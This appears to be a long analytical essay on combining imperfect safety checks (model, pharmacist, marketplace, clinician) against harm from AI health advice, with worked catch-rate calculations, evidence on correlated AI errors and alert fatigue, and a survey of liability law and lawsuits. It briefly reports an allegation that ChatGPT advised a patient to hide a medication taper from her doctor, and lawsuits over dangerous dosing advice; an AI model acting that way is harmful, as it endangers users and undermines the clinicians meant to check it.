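Bergsbaken recommends using AI tools alongside other resources. For a dose, these could be the medicine's official label or a pharmacist. Doctors can also take the diagnosis and test results from the patient's record and form their own view before they look at the chatbot's suggestion. In a suspected poisoning, a poison centre can give a second opinion, as long as the person who answers the call isn't consulting the same AI tool.

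## Calculating what several checks catch together

No single check comes close to stopping every harmful plan. But someone whose plan gets past the model may still see a pharmacist, and if the plan gets past the pharmacist too, they may mention it to a doctor. Before paying for another check, it makes sense to work out how much harm the existing ones prevent together.

### Reason's Swiss cheese

Safety specialists often picture a series of imperfect checks as slices of Swiss cheese between a hazard and the people it could hurt, as the psychologist James Reason did in *Human error* (2000). The holes in each slice open, close and move around. A hole in one slice normally does no harm because the next slice is solid at that point, but an accident happens when holes in every slice briefly line up.

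Some holes are active failures, which are mistakes by people dealing directly with the patient, such as a pharmacist forgetting to ask about other medicines. Others are latent conditions, which come from earlier decisions by managers and designers and can go unnoticed for years. Reason's examples include understaffing, alarms that staff can't trust and procedures that don't work in practice. An order form with no space for the buyer's purpose would also be a latent condition. He thought latent conditions were the better target because an organisation can find and fix them before anyone is hurt, whereas active failures keep occurring however many it corrects.

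*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the Swiss cheese model to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. It also reviews the model's critics, some of whom find the model too generic to guide decisions. A survey in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) supports this complaint. Its 85 respondents, mostly health-care quality specialists, said they knew the model well. When they could tick several ways of making care safer, 89% ticked plugging a hole and only 32% adding a slice. Both fit the model, but it gives no way to tell which would prevent more harm.

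The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objects that Reason's model assumes barriers fail independently. She also considers it a new version of an old theory in which the causes of an accident fall like dominoes. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, answers that in Reason's model one barrier's failure doesn't cause the next to fail. But he concedes that real barriers are often not fully independent, and that the failure of one sometimes does cause the rest to fail. The Wan case may be an example, if ChatGPT did advise her to hide the taper from her doctor, as the complaint alleges. Reason never meant the model as a theory that an experiment could refute, so he could accept much of this. But anyone who uses it to calculate a number has to account for whether the barriers are independent.

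### Multiplying what each layer misses

If layers fail independently, the share of harm left is the product of what each one misses:

share of harm left = (1 − catch rate of layer 1) × (1 − catch rate of layer 2) × …

with one term for every layer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to attacks on AI systems, and remarks that everyone recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth".

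This example uses assumed figures to illustrate how much each check contributes. It starts with 1,000 people whose plan to use a nonprescription medicine would harm them. Every case passes through the model, which detects the problem in 60%, and 70% of those people change course. The model therefore catches 1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of cases, leaving 580. Half of the remaining people then buy from a pharmacist, who notices the problem in 30% of them and persuades 90% of those to change course.

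| Pharmacy check | Coverage | Detection | Uptake | Catch rate | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | 0% | 580 |
| Pharmacist sees half the buyers | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 13.5% | 502 |
| Product moved behind the counter | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 27% | 423 |
| Behind the counter, with detection doubled | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 54% | 267 |

Doubling detection without moving the product would also leave 423 cases, because doubling any factor doubles the catch rate. The pharmacy could start with whichever change is cheaper. Each change also saves more cases when combined with the other. Better detection saves 78 cases when half the buyers see a pharmacist and 157 when all of them do. Uptake has much less room to improve. In the original arrangement, a pharmacist who persuaded everyone would save only nine more cases.

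A detection rate of 30% is probably too high for problems that depend on other illnesses or medicines, since German staff asked about these in only 7% of test visits. With 7% detection, 562 cases would remain in the original arrangement instead of 502. Moving the product behind the counter could also reduce detection by lengthening the queue. If detection fell from 30% to 20%, 476 cases would remain after the move instead of 423. That is still fewer than the original 502, but the reduction is only a third as large.

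### The same calculation on other routes

For a chemical bought online, suppose the model again leaves 580 cases, which is optimistic if many people ask only a bare chemistry question. Suppose also that 60% of buyers use a marketplace that checks orders, while the rest buy from sellers' own websites. Orders show so little about their purpose that the marketplace detects only 5% of the harmful ones, but it can stop 90% of those it detects. Its catch rate is 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 2.7%, which leaves 564 cases.

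If the marketplace asked buyers what the product was for and this raised detection to 40%, 455 cases would remain. If it instead stopped every order it already detects, 563 would remain. A marketplace in this position should therefore improve detection before it spends anything on enforcement.

Changing the dose of a medicine at home involves no sale. Suppose 20% of people see a clinician in time, and the clinician notices the change in 30% of them and persuades 90% of those. That leaves 549 of the 580 cases. Doubling the clinician's detection rate would leave 517. Even a clinician who noticed every change and persuaded every patient would leave 464, because most people wouldn't see one in time. Raising the model's detection rate from 60% to 80%, with the clinician unchanged, would leave 416. On this route, money is better spent on improving the model, unless that is much more expensive or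 turns out not to work.

### When layers miss the same cases

All these results assume independence. Suppose instead that a model and a pharmacist each catch half of all harmful cases. If they fail independently, a quarter of the cases get past both. But suppose that 40% of people withhold the key fact, such as kidney disease, from both. Neither check can catch these people. To reach 50% overall, each must catch 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 83% of the others and miss 17% of them. The share of harm left is then

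0.4 + 0.6 × 0.167 × 0.167 = 0.417

or about 42%. Separate audits wouldn't reveal the problem, because each check still catches half of all cases. But of the 500 cases per 1,000 that the model misses, the pharmacist now stops only 83 instead of 250.

Adding another check of the same kind would help very little. If it also caught half of all cases and depended on the same fact, it would reduce the number left from 417 to 403. A check against the person's medical record that caught only 30% of cases would reduce the number from 417 to 292, provided it worked equally well on people who withheld the fact.

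Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar argument about techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, they do so 10% of the time, the same as a single safeguard. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique that fails in different circumstances over a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also recommends several independent layers of safeguards for AI, including controls outside the model.

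Checks that use different software don't necessarily fail independently. Leveson and John Knight tested this long before chatbots, in an experiment recounted in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). Programs that different people wrote separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. The same could be true of two pharmacists.

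AI models seem to have the same problem, which matters when a seller or doctor checks a chatbot's advice with another AI tool. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

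Asking more models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models in a forecasting test, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. None of these tests was about taking medicines, so their figures shouldn't be used in the formula. But given these results, it is unsafe to enter two AI checks as independent layers without testing them together.

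To test the checks jointly, researchers could put the same 200 harmful cases through both, with scripts that specify which facts the person reveals only if asked. If each check catches half the cases and they are independent, about 50 should get past both. In the example where 40% of people withhold the key fact, about 83 would. The scripts need to reflect what real people withhold, or the test will just reproduce its designers' assumptions.

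### When one check changes another

Cases that reach a later layer also differ from those the first layer stopped. In the pharmacy example, the 580 remaining people include 400 whose problem the model didn't detect and 180 who ignored its warning. The 180 may also be harder for a pharmacist to persuade. If the pharmacist's uptake among them were 50% instead of 90%, 513 cases would remain instead of 502. This loss is much smaller than the one from a shared missing fact, so fixing it would be less urgent.

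One layer can also make another work better. Suppose the model reminds everyone to mention their illnesses and other medicines at the counter, and this raises the pharmacist's detection rate from 30% to 55%. The two layers would then leave 436 cases instead of 502, even if the reminder didn't change anyone's mind by itself. For a developer that can't verify what users reveal, this may be one of the easiest improvements to make.

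Adding a check can increase harm if people relax because they expect another layer to catch the problem. Suppose a pharmacist is the only check, sees 90% of cases and catches 60% of those. The pharmacist then catches 54% of all cases and leaves 460 of 1,000. A new model check catches 10% of all cases, but the pharmacist relies on it and now catches only 50% of the cases they see, or 45% of the total. The model misses 90% and the pharmacist misses 55%, so together they miss 0.9 × 0.55 = 49.5%, or 495 cases, which is 35 more than the pharmacist missed alone.

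Sagan raised this kind of concern about guards at nuclear plants in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, arguing that more guards could sometimes increase the risk they were meant to reduce. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn agreed that such effects were real and added others, but argued that they don't rule out a substantial benefit from extra guards. The same is true of extra safety checks, so an organisation adding one should measure what happens at the existing checks instead of assuming that they will carry on as before or get worse.

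### Rare harms and false alarms

A check can have a high detection rate and still be useless in practice if it also flags too many harmless cases. Suppose 100,000 people buy a chemical online and ten of them plan to swallow it. A check based on their orders flags 80% of the ten and only 2% of the others:

- correct flags: 10 × 0.8 = 8
- false flags: 99,990 × 0.02 = about 2,000

Only about one flag in 250 is right. For half of the flags to be right, the check could wrongly flag only eight of the 99,990 harmless buyers.

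The result depends mainly on how rare the harm is. German pharmacists found a problem in 17.6% of nonprescription requests. At that rate, the same check would flag about 14,100 of 100,000 customers correctly and 1,600 wrongly, so roughly nine in ten flags would be right. If harm is rarer in a marketplace, a larger share of the flags there would be wrong, even if the check performs equally well on each buyer. A check that has worked well at a pharmacy counter may then be a poor choice.

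Suppose the marketplace holds every flagged order and a staff member spends ten minutes on each. That takes about 335 hours, or 42 hours for each correct flag. Some of the eight people correctly flagged will still insist on buying, and 2,000 others will have to wait for their pool cleaner. Staff will also have trouble staying alert when only one in 250 flagged orders comes from a dangerous buyer.

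A label clearly warning buyers not to eat the product avoids this because nobody has to sort the buyers or hold their orders. The label may be worth having even if it changes the minds of only two of the ten, but the seller can't count on a larger effect until someone measures it.

Buyers can answer a single question about purpose in a few seconds, and staff need to look only at the worrying answers. Suppose six of the ten people truthfully choose "food or cooking", and 20 others choose it by mistake. Following up all 26 orders at ten minutes each takes a little over four hours, or 43 minutes for each dangerous order found. The question misses two people whom the other check would have flagged, but it leaves few enough orders for staff to review manually. Manual holds suit rare harms only after a quick check like this has reduced the number of orders to review, or when harmless orders almost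 never have the warning sign.

### What happens when people see too many alerts

People who receive frequent warnings often override them, as happens with drug alerts in hospitals and pharmacies. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) combined the results of earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of alerts about drug interactions. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

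A doctor may have good reason to override an alert, such as already knowing about the interaction and having arranged extra blood tests. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across the studies, so the 79.8% can't be converted into an uptake of 20.2%. Alert fatigue, the usual explanation for overrides, is also hard to measure. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in a review of earlier reviews that it is often blamed but poorly defined.

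Pharmacy data better illustrate how overriding alerts can become routine. Zhao, Schneider and Decker, in *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts*, examined nine US outpatient pharmacies in the last three months of 2024, when 73 pharmacists overrode 93,010 alerts, or about 1,270 each. They chose "Clinician Reviewed", the first of four buttons, 89.4% of the time. They gave a written explanation for only 78 of 6,923 overridden alerts about severe or contraindicated drug combinations.

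The records include only overridden alerts, so they can't show how often pharmacists acted on one. A pharmacist may also have checked carefully and written nothing. But 28.9% of the alerts were about food, which pharmacists considered of little use at that stage, while 7.4% were about interactions between drugs. Zhao and colleagues suggest moving the food advice to labels and conversations with patients, so that it no longer distracts from more serious alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians who get into the habit of overriding such alerts can miss the true alarms too.

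Stronger alerts get more attention. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that at one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of problem prescriptions, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 0.99%. Part of the difference may come from the prescriptions themselves, because the hospital chose the alert level by type of problem. If every alert were mandatory, a false alarm would block a patient's treatment instead of only annoying the doctor. The study recommends mandatory alerts for contraindications and reminders for low-risk problems.

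An alert that changes a prescription may not prevent harm. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts modestly changed prescribing, but the drop in the harmful interactions they targeted was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.86, with a plausible range of 0.56 to 1.34). This result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit or with none. Anyone who measures uptake by changed decisions should therefore also count injuries where there are enough to count.

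### A procedure for placing checks

Engineers have long done similar calculations for chemical plants and fuel depots, using layer of protection analysis. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) explains that a layer counts only if it is independent, works without help from another layer, and has records to prove both. Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen with no protection, account for each layer, and compare the result with a target. If the risk is still too high, they consider more protection, as Chambers sets out in a later paper.

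The method can be adapted to AI health advice as follows:

1. List the routes to one specific harm, such as kidney damage from ibuprofen. Case reports, poison-centre calls and complaints show which routes exist, and sales figures show where people buy the product. Set a target for how much harm is acceptable, or there will be no reason to stop adding checks.

2. Estimate coverage, detection and uptake for every layer on each route. For coverage, ask people who were harmed where they got the product and whom they spoke to first. For detection, use test conversations, test orders or simulated patients with a known problem. For uptake, follow people after the warning to learn whether they changed their plan or bought the product elsewhere. Put some of the same test cases through several layers to see whether they fail together.

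3. Find the weakest factor that someone can realistically improve. A clinician's coverage may be the lowest number on the list, but giving everyone an extra appointment would cost far more than adding a question to a chatbot's answer. Repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible value for each estimate. If the best choice changes, collect better data on that estimate before spending money.

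4. Change one thing, preferably in a random half of the shops or orders. Record the staff time and the number of harmless customers affected as well as the cases caught. If the pharmacy moves a product behind the counter and trains its staff in the same week, it won't know which change helped.

5. Measure all the factors again, including those at the other layers, and compare the harm left with the target. Repeat from step 3 if it is still too high.

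Even experienced engineers often do such calculations badly. After the accident at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of these calculations in detail. Most used some unsuitable or highly uncertain data. Some divided the cause of an accident into parts and treated these as independent, which could have made accidents look rarer than they were. Only one tested how changing an assumption affected the result, and it varied just one figure. Estimates of how often a pharmacist will notice a chatbot's mistake are likely to be even less certain, so a range of results reflects this uncertainty better than a single number.

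The three conditions also help to identify a layer that exists only on paper. Chambers describes a complete human check as "detect – think – do", and notes that companies often claim credit for detection alone. An alert to a marketplace employee who can't stop an order is incomplete in this way. The UK safety regulator does not count a supposedly separate check if the operator relies on the same sensor as the main system or has other demands on their time. A doctor who knows only what the chatbot told the patient to say is in much the same position, and so is a pharmacist who is meant to question every customer while running the till alone.

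Missing records are another warning sign. The organisation responsible for a check should be able to produce recent examples of cases the check stopped and results from test cases it was meant to stop. If the organisation has only a written policy or a count of warnings displayed, the calculation should use a catch rate of zero until someone tests the check. A log in which staff dismiss nearly every warning with the same button is hardly better evidence, although a test might show that some staff read the warnings first.

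## Deciding who must carry out the checks

Calculating which check would prevent the most harm doesn't settle who has to carry it out. A marketplace could ask buyers at checkout what they plan to use a product for, but usually no law requires it to. A pharmacist has a professional duty to make sure a medicine suits the customer, but can't do so when someone takes the packet from a supermarket shelf.

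### Knowledge, cost, profit and reach

The duty could go to whoever knows most about the danger, but in the bromide case that information was split between the AI model and the seller. The rule would also have to count what a company could easily find out, because otherwise companies would have a reason not to look.

Another ground is to choose whoever can prevent the harm with the least money, time and inconvenience to others. A third is profit, because it seems fair that a company earning money from a risky activity should bear the losses. But the profit on a tub of pool chemical is a few dollars, and a free chatbot user may bring in nothing. So profit is a better guide to who should pay for a check than to who should carry it out.

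Who must carry out the checks also depends on who reaches people with no other protection. Someone who stops taking a medicine at home may discuss it only with a chatbot, so the developer's duty to check matters more there than when a pharmacist is involved.

| Bromide purchase | Knows the danger | Can act cheaply | Profits | Reaches people without other protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | If the user mentions eating the product | Yes, one change covers every user | From subscriptions, if any | Yes |
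| Marketplace or seller | Knows the product but not the purpose | Yes, with a label or question | From the sale | Only its own customers |
| Doctor or pharmacist | Yes, if consulted | Not for every buyer | No | No |
| Buyer | Knows the purpose but not the danger | Yes, if he thinks to look it up | No | – |

### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the argument from cost in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted accident law to be just and, within that limit, to minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. The "cheapest cost avoider" is the party who can reduce this total most cheaply. If that party has to pay for the accidents, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

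In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff argued that a court only has to decide who was in the best position to judge which precautions were worth their cost and to take them. The court doesn't need to make that judgment itself, as it does in a negligence case when it decides whether the defendant took reasonable care.

An invented example shows how the argument applies to the bromide purchase. In it, 100,000 people buy the chemical, ten of them plan to swallow it, and each poisoning costs $60,000.

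| Check | Cost of the check | Poisonings left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10 | $600,000 |
| Warning label on the listing | $2,000 | 8 | $482,000 |
| Marketplace asks the purpose | $10,000 | 5 | $310,000 |
| Chatbot asks the purpose | $30,000 | 4 | $270,000 |
| A professional approves every order | $5,000,000 | 1 | $5,060,000 |

Requiring professional approval prevents the most poisonings, but it is by far the worst choice because it costs $50 per buyer and nearly all buyers only want to clean a pool.

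The developer is narrowly the cheapest avoider. If several of the ten got the idea from a website and the chatbot's question prevented only three poisonings, the total would be $450,000, and the duty should go to the marketplace. The marketplace would also be the cheapest avoider if only one buyer in 100,000 planned to swallow the chemical ($40,000 against $54,000). However, the chatbot's question could also protect people who ask about many other chemicals, so counting its whole cost against bromide overstates the developer's cost.

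Looking for a single cheapest avoider can also leave out a worthwhile check. If the two questions fail independently, asking both would leave two poisonings and a total cost of $160,000, which is lower than the total for either question alone.

Counting only the effort of acting, the man himself was the cheapest avoider, since he could have looked up sodium bromide in a few minutes. He also had the strongest incentive, because he was the one who would fall ill. But he didn't know there was a danger, so he had no reason to check. Calabresi and Hirschoff's version allows for this, because someone unaware of a risk can't weigh it.

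When it is unclear who could prevent a harm at the lowest cost, Calabresi suggests placing the cost of the harm on whoever can most easily pay others to prevent it. This is a reason to choose the marketplace, which already has a contract with each of its sellers and could make a warning label a condition of listing. A chatbot developer has no contract with most of the shops its users buy from.

### Four positions on who should answer

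Some people think developers should be held responsible for health advice in the same way as professionals. Sam Nelson died of an accidental overdose in May 2025 after following ChatGPT's medical advice, according to Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a statement from his parents' lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that the parents argue ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by recommending doses. A pharmacist who gave such advice could lose their registration, and it seems odd to ask less of a company that offers the same service to millions.

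The law requires doctors to take reasonable care, which includes asking for what they need to know, but it doesn't require them to be right every time. A court could apply the same standard to a developer, even though a chatbot can't examine a patient and has only the conversation and any records the user has linked. The court could consider whether the model asked about the purpose or used the kidney disease already in the chat history. Developers can object that a company that had to answer for its advice as a doctor does might stop discussing health at all, and that people without a doctor would lose most. But an unhelpful refusal could also fall short of reasonable care.

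Others would hold platforms responsible for what they sell. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, argues in *Washington Supreme Court Allows Suicide Kit Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* that Amazon's data on its users gives it greater insight into how they are likely to use products, and that it shouldn't use this data for its own gain while disclaiming responsibility for predictable harm. *Scott If That Isn't Superseding Cause Then We Don't Know What Is*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, objects that the buyers were strangers to Amazon, so the company would owe a duty to the entire world. It also argues that only banning the chemical could have stopped such determined people. The second objection is much weaker when the buyer has made an honest mistake, because a warning or question may be enough. Even for people in a crisis, a marketplace could limit sales to verified businesses or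 stop recommending products that make the danger worse.

A third view is that professionals should remain the check. They have training, insurance and a regulator, and they can refuse to supply a product. But the man in the bromide case wouldn't have gone to a pharmacy just because pharmacists had a duty to check. A government can require people to see a professional by making a product prescription-only, as Australia did with codeine. That is reasonable for a medicine with serious risks and few benefits, but for a pool chemical it would be the $5 million option in the table.

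Finally, adults may have a right to take their own risks. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill accepted warning labels on poisons but opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would make poisons expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses. To deter poisoners, he wanted sellers to record each sale and ask what the poison was for. Strict gates are hardest on people who can't reach or afford a doctor, and a chatbot may be the best source of advice they have.

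However, the man in the bromide case hadn't chosen to risk poisoning, because he didn't know about the risk. Mill discusses this too, using the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back without infringing his liberty, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is time, a warning is usually enough, and he may then decide for himself. A wrong answer is also most dangerous for people without a doctor, because no later check is likely to catch it. They need a chatbot to ask better questions more than to refuse.

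For the bromide purchase, these arguments support modest duties on two companies. The developer should have its model ask what a chemical substitute is for, and the marketplace should show a warning and act on reports that people are eating the product. Neither company needs to stop a buyer who understands the danger. Blocking the sale is easier to justify when a single mistake can kill.

### Chatbots that pose as professionals

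California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars developers and deployers from using words in an AI system's advertising or functions that imply a licensed human is providing its health advice. The state's licensing boards enforce the rule. The Nelson complaint includes a claim under a state provision of this kind, but the courts may have to decide whether families can rely on it directly.

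The rule prohibits a chatbot from presenting itself as a professional, such as a nurse, even if its advice is good. It doesn't stop a chatbot that introduces itself as an AI from recommending a dangerous dose, so it would have made no difference in the bromide case unless the chatbot had claimed to be a professional.

California's older ban on unlicensed practice is broader because it covers anyone who diagnoses or prescribes without a licence, whatever title they use. Several lawsuits test whether it applies to chatbots. The Winters suit accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, CBS News reports, and the Wan family makes a similar claim about the schedule for stopping an epilepsy drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In another case, a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law when it advised him on treating his mental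 health problems (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026)). The courts haven't yet ruled on these claims. If the plaintiffs win, developers will have to work out where general information ends and prescribing begins, which is difficult when users ask about their own tablets.

In 2025, Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. In the UK, the Medical Act 1983 makes it an offence to wilfully and falsely pretend to be a doctor, but giving medical advice is not in itself reserved for doctors.

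### When a chatbot is a medical device

If a chatbot counts as a medical device, its maker may need to show a regulator that it is safe before selling it. In the US, the EU and the UK, whether it counts as one depends mainly on what the maker intends it for.

US law defines a device as a product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other purposes. The FDA can infer that intention from a company's claims, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Congress has exempted some software that supports health professionals' decisions, provided the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. That exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. Another exemption covers software for a healthy lifestyle if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The American Medical Association wants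 Congress to have the FDA clarify which health AI products belong in which group.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation relies more heavily on the maker's words, including labels, instructions and advertising. Its preamble excludes "software for general purposes, even when used in a healthcare setting". The UK's definition also depends on what the maker intends. In 2023 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) wrote that a general-purpose language model was unlikely to be a device if its developer made no medical claims, but that one adapted for medical purposes probably would be.

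A developer can therefore keep a general chatbot outside these rules largely by describing it as general, even if millions of people use it for medical advice. That is defensible for a product that also writes cover letters, since regulators can't review every use of it. It is harder to defend once the developer adds a health feature, invites users to link their medical records and advertises the model's scores on health tests. At least in the US, evidence of the company's intention includes the feature's design and marketing, as well as any disclaimer that it is not for diagnosis or treatment.

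### What developers' terms can exclude

Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The policies mostly set out what users may do, and OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed. Someone who asks about their own medication still gets an answer without a professional's involvement, and OpenAI can argue that the user should have consulted one.

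OpenAI's US terms have also capped its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater. But under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business can't use its terms to exclude or limit liability to consumers for death or injury resulting from its negligence. The injured person still has to prove negligence, which is difficult without access to the chat log or the developer's tests.

### Whether wrong advice is a defective product

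A person harmed by a defective product can often claim without proving that the maker was careless, but courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a US federal appeals court rejected claims by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that wrong health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction.

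A developer can design a chatbot to ask why the reader wants to know and to take their kidney disease into account. A book can't do either, which weakens any comparison developers make between a chatbot's answer and the mushroom guide. The court in *Winter* also suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed for alleged defects in its app, rather than for the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties later settled, so the court never issued a final ruling on those claims.

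The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, but its preamble excludes information. Courts will have to decide whether a wrong dose in an AI's advice is information or the result of a software defect. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

### Liability on marketplaces

The most important recent ruling on marketplaces is the Washington Supreme Court's *Scott v. Amazon.com*, from 19 February 2026. The families of four people aged 17 to 27 sued Amazon after their relatives died by suicide using a chemical bought on its website. According to the main opinion (Whitener, 2026), the families allege that parents began warning Amazon's customer service in 2018. They say that when the FDA wrote to Amazon and one of the brands in March 2021, that brand immediately stopped selling the chemical, but Amazon went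 on selling other brands. They also allege that Amazon's website recommended other products that could assist a suicide, and that the company deleted reviews by grieving relatives.

Amazon argued that the law treats suicide as the buyer's own act, so the seller is not the legal cause of the death. The court disagreed, holding that Amazon has a duty to take reasonable care when selling the chemical and that a jury must decide whether the deaths were a foreseeable result. The ruling allows the case to proceed, but the families still have to prove their allegations, and Amazon can still argue that the buyers misused the product.

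The decision has already affected another case. In 2023 a federal judge dismissed claims over two teenagers' deaths involving the same chemical (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Avoids Liability for Suicides With Chemicals Sold on Site*, 2023). The Ninth Circuit reversed that dismissal in 2026 in *Nicolas McCarthy v. Amzn*, citing *Scott*. Courts in other states have reached different conclusions about Amazon's liability. Ohio's top court ruled in 2020 that Amazon was not liable for a teenager's death from caffeine powder because it had too little control over the product to be a "supplier". Two California appeals courts have ruled that Amazon could be liable to customers.

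A claim over the bromide purchase would be much weaker than *Scott*. The families in *Scott* accuse Amazon of ignoring years of warnings, but nobody has reported that a marketplace was warned about people eating sodium bromide. In a separate opinion, Justice Mungia would require sellers to warn buyers and take reasonable steps against misuse, but that opinion concerns a product that kills quickly and has no household use, whereas sodium bromide has a household use and harmed the man slowly. Reporting cases to sellers has a legal effect as well as a practical one, because a marketplace that received a poison centre's report and did nothing would find it harder to defend a claim over the next poisoning.

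In the EU, a marketplace can be liable under the new directive if it presents a product as though it were the supplier and fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked. But the claimant must still show a defect, and correctly labelled pool chemicals that someone chose to eat may not have one. The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers impose safety duties on online marketplaces, but these would protect a mistaken buyer only if they covered foreseeable misuse.

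### The UK commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. In its call for evidence, the Commission asked who should be liable when, for example, an AI tool is right and a professional wrongly overrides it, according to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026). The commissioners had already agreed that unclear liability was holding back the use of AI. The call drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the 73% figure isn't a measure of public opinion.

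The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission wants new AI models to start under close supervision and regulators to monitor devices for as long as they are in use. It also recommends stronger enforcement powers and a way for the public to look up safety problems with a particular device. The government has not yet responded.

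HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission proposes sharing responsibility among manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators, each with distinct duties. The commission says contracts between manufacturers and providers should state who controls which risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Many makers of AI software currently register their own products in Class I, the lowest-risk group. The commission thinks some of these products need more oversight, and it wants a clearer definition of a medical device.

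Contracts would help when a hospital buys an AI tool, but they would do little for a pharmacist whose customer used ChatGPT at home. The pharmacy has no agreement with the chatbot's developer, and the customer isn't using a healthcare provider's AI. In such cases, the proposed change to the device definition may matter more than the shared model, if the government decides the definition should cover chatbots people use for health.

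### Liability sinks and checks on paper

A month later, on 11 October, Mark DasGupta of the Pharmacists' Defence Association (PDA) warned at the Pharmacy Show in Birmingham that pharmacists could become "liability sinks" while AI regulation is at an early stage (Bone, 2026, *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association*). A liability sink is a person who takes the legal blame for a system they don't control. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues had used the term for doctors in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). The Pharmacy Show's programme describes a growing gap between professional responsibility and control over the system.

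The PDA represents pharmacists, so it has an interest in limiting their liability, but the mechanism it describes is real. *What are the risks of using AI in pharmacy*, from the legal directory Chambers, explains that an injured patient might sue only the pharmacist. The pharmacist and their insurer would then have to decide whether to pursue the AI provider for a contribution, which is difficult and costly. The GPhC sets out what it expects of pharmacists, pharmacy technicians and owners who use AI in *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in pharmacy* (2026), but it doesn't regulate the tools themselves. It has promised to develop joint principles on AI with other health regulators, according to *Pharmacy regulator among health bodies committing to joint guidance on AI regulations* (Bone, 2026).

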